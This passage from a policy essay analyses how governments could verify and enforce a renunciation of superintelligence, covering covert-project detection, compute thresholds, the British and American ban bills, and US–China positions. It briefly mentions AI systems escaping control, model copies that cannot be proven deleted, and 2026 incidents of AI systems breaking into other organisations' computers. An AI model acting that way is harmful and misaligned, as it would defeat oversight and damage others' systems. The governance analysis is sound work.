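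*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, but only eight are aimed at covert projects. The first is to encourage whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar program for AI, with asylum for informants' families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention, with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. Interviewees may lie, and scientists have not shown that polygraphs reliably catch them.

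Inspectors with a warrant could search offices and computers for the records that researchers tend to keep of their experiments. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so. A right to inspect does little to deter cheating if governments are too cautious to use it.

### What the odds mean for deterrence

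In the compliance inequality, a rival complies when (*p* − *q*)*P* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. Parshall's test on 804 meters can supply values for *p* and *q*. The simplest screen caught at least 74 percent of the simulated sites it was meant to catch, and when there were no such sites it flagged 17 meters, or about 2 percent. If the authorities shut down and punished every site they flagged, *p* would be 0.74 and *q* would be 0.02. The penalty would then deter anyone whose gain was less than about 2.8 times the penalty.

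If the authorities acted on only half of their alarms, both probabilities would halve, and the gain would have to be less than about six-tenths of the penalty for deterrence to work. Doubt about whether the authorities will act therefore weakens deterrence more here than the screen missing a quarter of the sites.

These numbers apply to small illegal sites on a grid that the authorities control. None of the studies measures the chance of finding a secret government project in China or the United States, which is the number a declaration would depend on most.

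### Why the odds get worse

Projects become harder to detect as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart calculate that if the compute needed falls threefold a year, a training run that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024, few enough for satellites to miss. Chips' energy efficiency also improves about 1.6-fold a year, so the same project's power use would fall even faster, from 10 MW to about 0.4 MW.

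The same trend undermines a fixed training threshold. Suppose governments ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and that training the smallest dangerous model would take far more than that today. The table shows how long it would take until someone could train this model while staying under the limit, at the two ends of Barnett's range and at a rate in between.

| Operations the dangerous model needs today | Compute needed falls 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
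|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 10^26 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 13 months |
| 10^27 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 20 months |

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so nobody knows which row is right, and governments would have to guess where to set the limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a strict limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A higher limit is easier to police. A run of 10^27 operations spread over two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW, and satellites should find it if the chips are in one place. But a limit that high allows much more powerful models and leaves less of a safety margin.

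Banning research into better methods would slow the erosion. Rahman assumes that under a treaty like MIRI's, the compute needed would fall by a factor of only 1.5 each year, so a thousandfold margin would last 17 years instead of six. But such a ban would be hard to verify. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

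Scher also gives reasons for hope. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them on more chips, which others may notice. Making the research a crime would deter most people. Scher guesses that research effort would drop to 1 to 10 percent of its former level, but calls this speculative.

AI systems that do research would weaken detection methods that rely on people. A project with fewer human staff has fewer potential informants, and inspectors cannot find it by noticing which leading researchers have disappeared. Inspectors could monitor these systems more closely than human researchers, with fewer legal objections, but only if they knew where the systems were running.

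Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, finding large clusters is no longer enough. Barnett explains that developers routinely save many copies during training, spread across many chips, and that nobody has found a way to prove that every copy has been deleted. Monitors would have to watch every cluster that could run the model, however small. Barnett also thinks no clear signal would show when control had become impossible, so governments might find out only afterwards. Governments therefore have good reason to start tracking chips early, even if they have not decided whether to ban anything.

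### Who would be hiding it

A great power, a smaller state outside any agreement, and a private company or group would leave different traces. The ratings in the table are rough judgements based on these studies.

| Method | Great power | Smaller state outside the agreement | Company or private group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Partial, especially if it makes its own chips | Good for new chips, poor for smuggled ones | Good for chips it bought legally |
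| Satellite images | Good for large sites | Good for large sites | Good for large sites |
| Grid monitoring | Only with its permission | Very unlikely | Good if its host government cooperates |
| Inspections | Only under an agreement | Very unlikely | Good, with a warrant |
| Interviews | Only under an agreement | Very unlikely | Good if its host government cooperates |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Uncertain | Uncertain | Good for large companies, poor for small groups |

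A great power is the hardest developer to catch because it can refuse inspectors and run its own counter-espionage. Police cannot reach it, and sanctions would put only limited pressure on it. A declaration might persuade it to stop if the declaration convinced its government that stopping was safe and led to mutual inspections. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite their mistrust. For now, the size of the project also makes detection easier, because a great power that wanted to win would probably want more than a few thousand chips and could not be sure of hiding them.

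As with nuclear weapons, sanctions could deter smaller states that trade heavily with the coalition. Export controls could slow most of the rest, which have to import their chips. A declaration would have little direct effect on an already isolated country, but it could persuade other countries to stop selling to it. The worst case would be a state that already had a large stock of untracked chips and took in researchers from abroad.

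An AI company is much easier to police while it stays in its home country. Scher regards the established companies as generally law-abiding, and inspectors already know who they are. Governments could station auditors inside them, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. A company that moved abroad would have to move its staff and find new chips. Others would probably notice both, and governments could then press the host country to act.

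A small group working from a model released by someone else is a different problem, because it may need very little hardware. A group with strong convictions would also not care about sanctions or a declaration. Police could catch some of these groups through informants, undercover operations or the groups' own publications. Scher expects such groups to progress slowly unless they discover a completely new approach. Governments can do much more before a model is released, by stopping companies from publishing any that would give such a group a dangerous head start.

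### False alarms and doubts about the declaring state

A method that finds more violators usually flags more innocent people too. Parshall tested a detector that looks for the regular pulses in power use that training produces, and set it to give about one false alarm a day on each power line. The United States has about 200,000 such lines, so a national system at that setting would raise about six million false alarms a month. Such alarms can help inspectors decide where to look, but no government could treat them as proof.

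Intelligence about a rival has the same problem. Suppose American leaders think there is a 5 percent chance that China has a secret project. If their agencies would detect 90 percent of real projects, but would also raise an alarm 5 percent of the time when there is none, about half of all alarms would be false. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because their agencies wrongly believed that it still had chemical and biological weapons. Attacking a nuclear power by mistake could be far worse, so the first response to an alarm should be a question or an inspection.

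A state that refuses an inspection has not necessarily broken its promise. It may want to protect a military data centre or fear that inspectors will steal its technology. Baker and colleagues note that governments could presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, as they do with nuclear safeguards. But if they punished every refusal, they would sometimes punish a state that had kept its promise.

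The declaring state would face the same suspicion. The United States has far more compute than China, so Beijing would have good reason to ask what American data centres were doing. Knowing where they are would not be enough to tell, because the same chips can run existing models or train a new one. One solution is to repeat part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, but Scher and Thiergart call building one "a tall order". As a last resort, a state could switch off its chips and let its rival's inspectors confirm that they stayed off, but it would then lose the income from its existing models.

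Some assurance would be easy to provide. Scher suggests that leaders publicly tell everyone in government and industry to report secret AI work, including work ordered by a superior. The precedent is a 1973 directive in which the head of the CIA told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A president could issue such an order on the day of the declaration, and rivals could read it. They would still want to know whether the people who came forward were safe.

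The timing of a renunciation also affects whether others can check it. Before a government has trained a superintelligence, inspectors can look for the chips and power that training would require. Once the government has trained one, it could delete every copy but would have no way to prove that it had.

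## What governments and publics have said

As of early December 2026, no government was known to have renounced superintelligence or threatened to act against countries that build it. The closest attempts were two bills, one in Britain and one in the United States, that would write a renunciation into law, but neither had the support of the government it would bind.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. He told Parliament that a superintelligence built in Britain would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two Houses, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back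 a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers. They wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Sobel says more than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's broader call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

The government had already answered a similar call in January, when the House of Lords debated an international moratorium. Liz Lloyd, the junior technology minister, replied that Britain would protect itself best by becoming a leader in developing and using AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). In September the government refused to back Sobel's bill but said it was "exploring" narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A month later, ministers were still struggling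 to agree how far any rules should go, according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but does not guarantee time to debate it. The bill's second reading was due on Friday 13 November, but MPs rarely reach such bills on a crowded Friday and probably did not debate this one. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, wanted binding rules and British leadership at the G20. Burnham had already called Britain "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation, a role that does not require Britain to renounce anything first.

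Even if the bill passed, foreign governments could infer less from it than its penalties suggest. Under ControlAI's draft, anyone who tried to build ASI in Britain could go to prison for life, and a company could lose a tenth of its worldwide turnover. Automating AI research would also be a crime. But work done wholly outside Britain would be legal, so Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, could move the forbidden work to the United States. Beijing would therefore learn little from the law about what the company would build.

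The draft also comes close to making a threat. Within six months, the home secretary would have to prepare plans for the possibility that somebody, in Britain or abroad, was building ASI, including how the armed forces and intelligence services would respond. A parliamentary committee would receive the full plans, and the public would see only a summary. That may be sensible preparation, but it cannot be expected to deter a rival, because Britain would not have announced its response.

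### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and published the text on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that company president Greg Brockman said might qualify as AGI.

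The definition of superintelligence changed between the two dates. The sponsors' first summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the bill itself covers a system that beats humans at most cognitive tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Dropping "match" is an improvement, because AI that merely equals people no longer counts as superintelligence. But if Brockman is right about Astra, AI may still be close to meeting the new definition.

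The bill combines this permanent ban with a temporary pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That threshold is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with nearly seven times as many operations as the bill's threshold. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls the "corporate death penalty".

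The sponsors rely on diplomacy to deal with foreign developers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the new department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The sponsors' summary adds export controls and cooperation with allies. None of this amounts to a red line, because China could not tell from it what would happen if a Chinese company went ahead.

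The bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Progressive Democrats also want their party's potential presidential candidates to take it up, Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Unless President Trump changes his position, the ban is therefore unlikely to become government policy before January 2029.

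Cappelletti names a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind among the current employees who endorsed the bill. The list of supporters may be the most encouraging detail for a suspicious rival, because people who have publicly asked for a ban would be more likely than most to report a company that broke it.

### Whether existing AI already breaks the rules

Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would bar anyone from developing, owning, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. In their press release, the sponsors complained that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen adds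 that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent, so a company could break the law without meaning to.

Schlangen's point concerns the precursor traits, so it does not show that current AI meets the definition of superintelligence. The sponsors partly answer it in their summary, where they expect the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems. But developers don't know how to reliably remove one ability from a model while leaving the rest intact, and the ban on owning such a system would apply in the meantime.

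The objection also complicates deterrence, because a government that adopted this line would have to demand that China give up systems it already had, as well as refrain from building new ones. Schelling thought it was generally harder to make an adversary undo something than to discourage one from starting. The United States would also have to dismantle its own systems before it could reasonably ask China to do the same.

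Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and thinks it might win some Republican votes. Recursive self-improvement is another name for the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. The bill would be easier to pass, but as a red line for other countries it would have the same weakness as any limit on automated research, because outsiders can hardly see such research.

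### The case that stopping alone helps China

ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, warned that the pause bill would sacrifice American competitiveness. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would delay medical and scientific progress. Others, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

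The timing supports them. The pause has no fixed end, and it does not depend on what China does. The Department of Homeland Security opened just over three months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it was formed by merging existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit scarce experts and then write rules for a technology that changes every few months. Two years seems a reasonable guess for that work. By Scher and colleagues' and Gan's estimates, the nearest Chinese company could catch up with a halted American industry in six to 12 months.

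Casar replied that no other industry sets its own safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulating American companies, but it doesn't answer the point about China. Sanders comes closer to answering it by urging Trump to negotiate a ban with President Xi Jinping. Supporters of the bill could also argue that a lead over China does little good if it ends in a system nobody controls, and that Chinese companies would progress more slowly without American models to learn from.

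These replies work better for the permanent ban than for the pause. A country gives up little by renouncing a system it could not control, whereas AI just above 10^25 operations has obvious commercial and military uses. Sanders and Casar could answer much of the objection by making the pause conditional. Like Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests, it could depend on the other side's restraint, perhaps running for six months and continuing only if China accepted the same limit. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for an agreement with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards. Such an agreement could let Washington check whether China was keeping to the pause.

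### What happens when all AI is called superintelligence

President Trump's position is almost the opposite of renouncing superintelligence. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States led China "by a lot" and would keep its lead. He again rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The same week, technology executives urged the UN to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), and more than twenty national leaders called for binding rules. Cappelletti notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI disagree with Trump and want more government oversight.

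Trump's decision to call all AI "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, complicates any declaration against building it. In the government's own vocabulary, a US promise not to build superintelligence would cover ordinary chatbots. Nobody would believe that, so officials would have to explain which systems they meant, and their explanation would define the actual red line.

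The new name also makes American intentions harder to read. "Superintelligence" in "whoever wins superintelligence" could refer to the AI industry as a whole, which would make the phrase an ordinary boast about economic competition. It could also mean a system far beyond human ability, in which case the president was announcing a race to build what a declaration would forbid. A Chinese analyst unsure of the meaning would be wise to prepare for such a race.

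The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for incidents. The Americans call the subject "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese call it AI. The channel could be useful because a government that sees something alarming could ask about it before acting. But the agreement does not commit either side to stop building anything. If the two governments later negotiated limits under these names, each could misunderstand what the other had promised. A limit of 10^25 operations would avoid this because it means the same in both languages.

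The administration is less opposed to controls than Trump's speech implies. By October it had a framework for advanced models that amounts to a licensing system, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. But it had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share models with other governments. The framework cannot reassure China while it is unpublished, even if it restrains American companies.

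### China's promises and its companies' aims

Chinese leaders talk about keeping AI under control, which is compatible with building superintelligence. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes Xi saying at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI will "always remain under human control". A foreign ministry spokesperson responded to a warning about AI from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". A government could hold both views and still think a superintelligence under its own control would be safe.

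The United States and China have made a narrow joint promise before. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up anything it wanted or offered the other a way to check compliance.

Chinese companies have stated more ambitious AI goals than the Chinese government has. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards the company's ultimate goal of ASI. This does not prove that the government shares that goal, and its main AI policy that year, "AI Plus", focused on spreading AI through industry and public services. But Beijing can restrain Alibaba, as it did in 2020 when it stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before trading was due to start. Washington can therefore reasonably assume that Beijing tolerates Alibaba's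 goal, just as Beijing can assume that Washington tolerates OpenAI's.

### What the polls asked

Polls suggest voters are more cautious than their governments. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 percent thought developers should either wait until superhuman AI was proven safe and controllable or never build it. In January 2025, 60 percent of British adults in a YouGov poll for ControlAI favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans.

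The wording of the American poll matters more than its sampling error, which is only about two percentage points with 2,000 people. The 64 percent combines people who want superintelligence never to exist with people who would accept it after enough testing. The second group might stop supporting a permanent ban as soon as a company announced that its system was safe. Campaigners also commissioned both polls, though that does not make the answers wrong.

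In a spring 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 percent preferred speed with fewer rules. This is better evidence of commitment than a poll that mentions no drawback. But people might answer differently if the risk were falling behind China, and safety rules are a much milder policy than a ban.

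None of these questions tested support for enforcing a ban abroad. Support for a ban can be much higher than support for enforcing it. In September 2013, shortly after the sarin attack on Ghouta, Gallup found that only 36 percent of Americans favoured military action to reduce Syria's ability to use chemical weapons, while 51 percent opposed it, though presumably few of those opponents approved of nerve gas. Similarly, a voter who wants nobody to build superintelligence may still refuse to accept car factories closing for lack of rare earths, let alone a war with China. A useful poll would describe a suspected Chinese project and ask which sanctions people would support, for how long, and how much hardship they would accept themselves.

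The polls are more relevant to a government's promise about its own conduct, since they suggest that voters might punish a president who broke it. All three predate the 2026 incidents in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers, so public support for limits may have grown since.

### How easily a successor could undo the promise

The legal form of a declaration determines whom it binds and who can cancel it.

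| Form | Whom it binds | How a government could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Nobody in law | Another speech |
| American executive order | Federal agencies, and companies where existing law allows | A new order from the same president or the next |
| Act of Congress | Companies, individuals and agencies | A new act, which needs the president's signature or two-thirds of each chamber |
| Act of Parliament | Companies and individuals, and the Crown if the act covers it | A new act, which needs only a simple majority in the Commons and perhaps a year's delay by the Lords |
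| Treaty | The state, in its dealings with other members | Usually formal notice, followed by a waiting period |

An act of Congress looks like the most durable form of declaration domestically, but it depends on the president to enforce it. In 2024 Congress banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. When the law took effect in January 2025, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, then extended the delay several times. A rival would have reason to discount a statute against superintelligence unless it led to prosecutions or closed data centres.

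A treaty would give other countries a legal right to complain about violations and, if it provided for inspections, a way to detect them. It would not necessarily last longer than a declaration. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice, without a vote in Congress. A rival could catch up in six months, so the MIRI draft's stricter withdrawal terms are worth having.

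A speech can work if the government then acts on it. Later presidents kept Nixon's promise on biological weapons, partly because the weapons were gone and the Senate had approved a treaty. An American president could similarly announce a halt, close the largest training projects within weeks and ask Congress for a law while inspectors were still negotiating access.

A Chinese promise would have different weaknesses. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, so Xi could keep a commitment longer than any American president. But no opposition party or independent court could stop him from breaking it, and a Chinese newspaper would be unlikely to report the breach.
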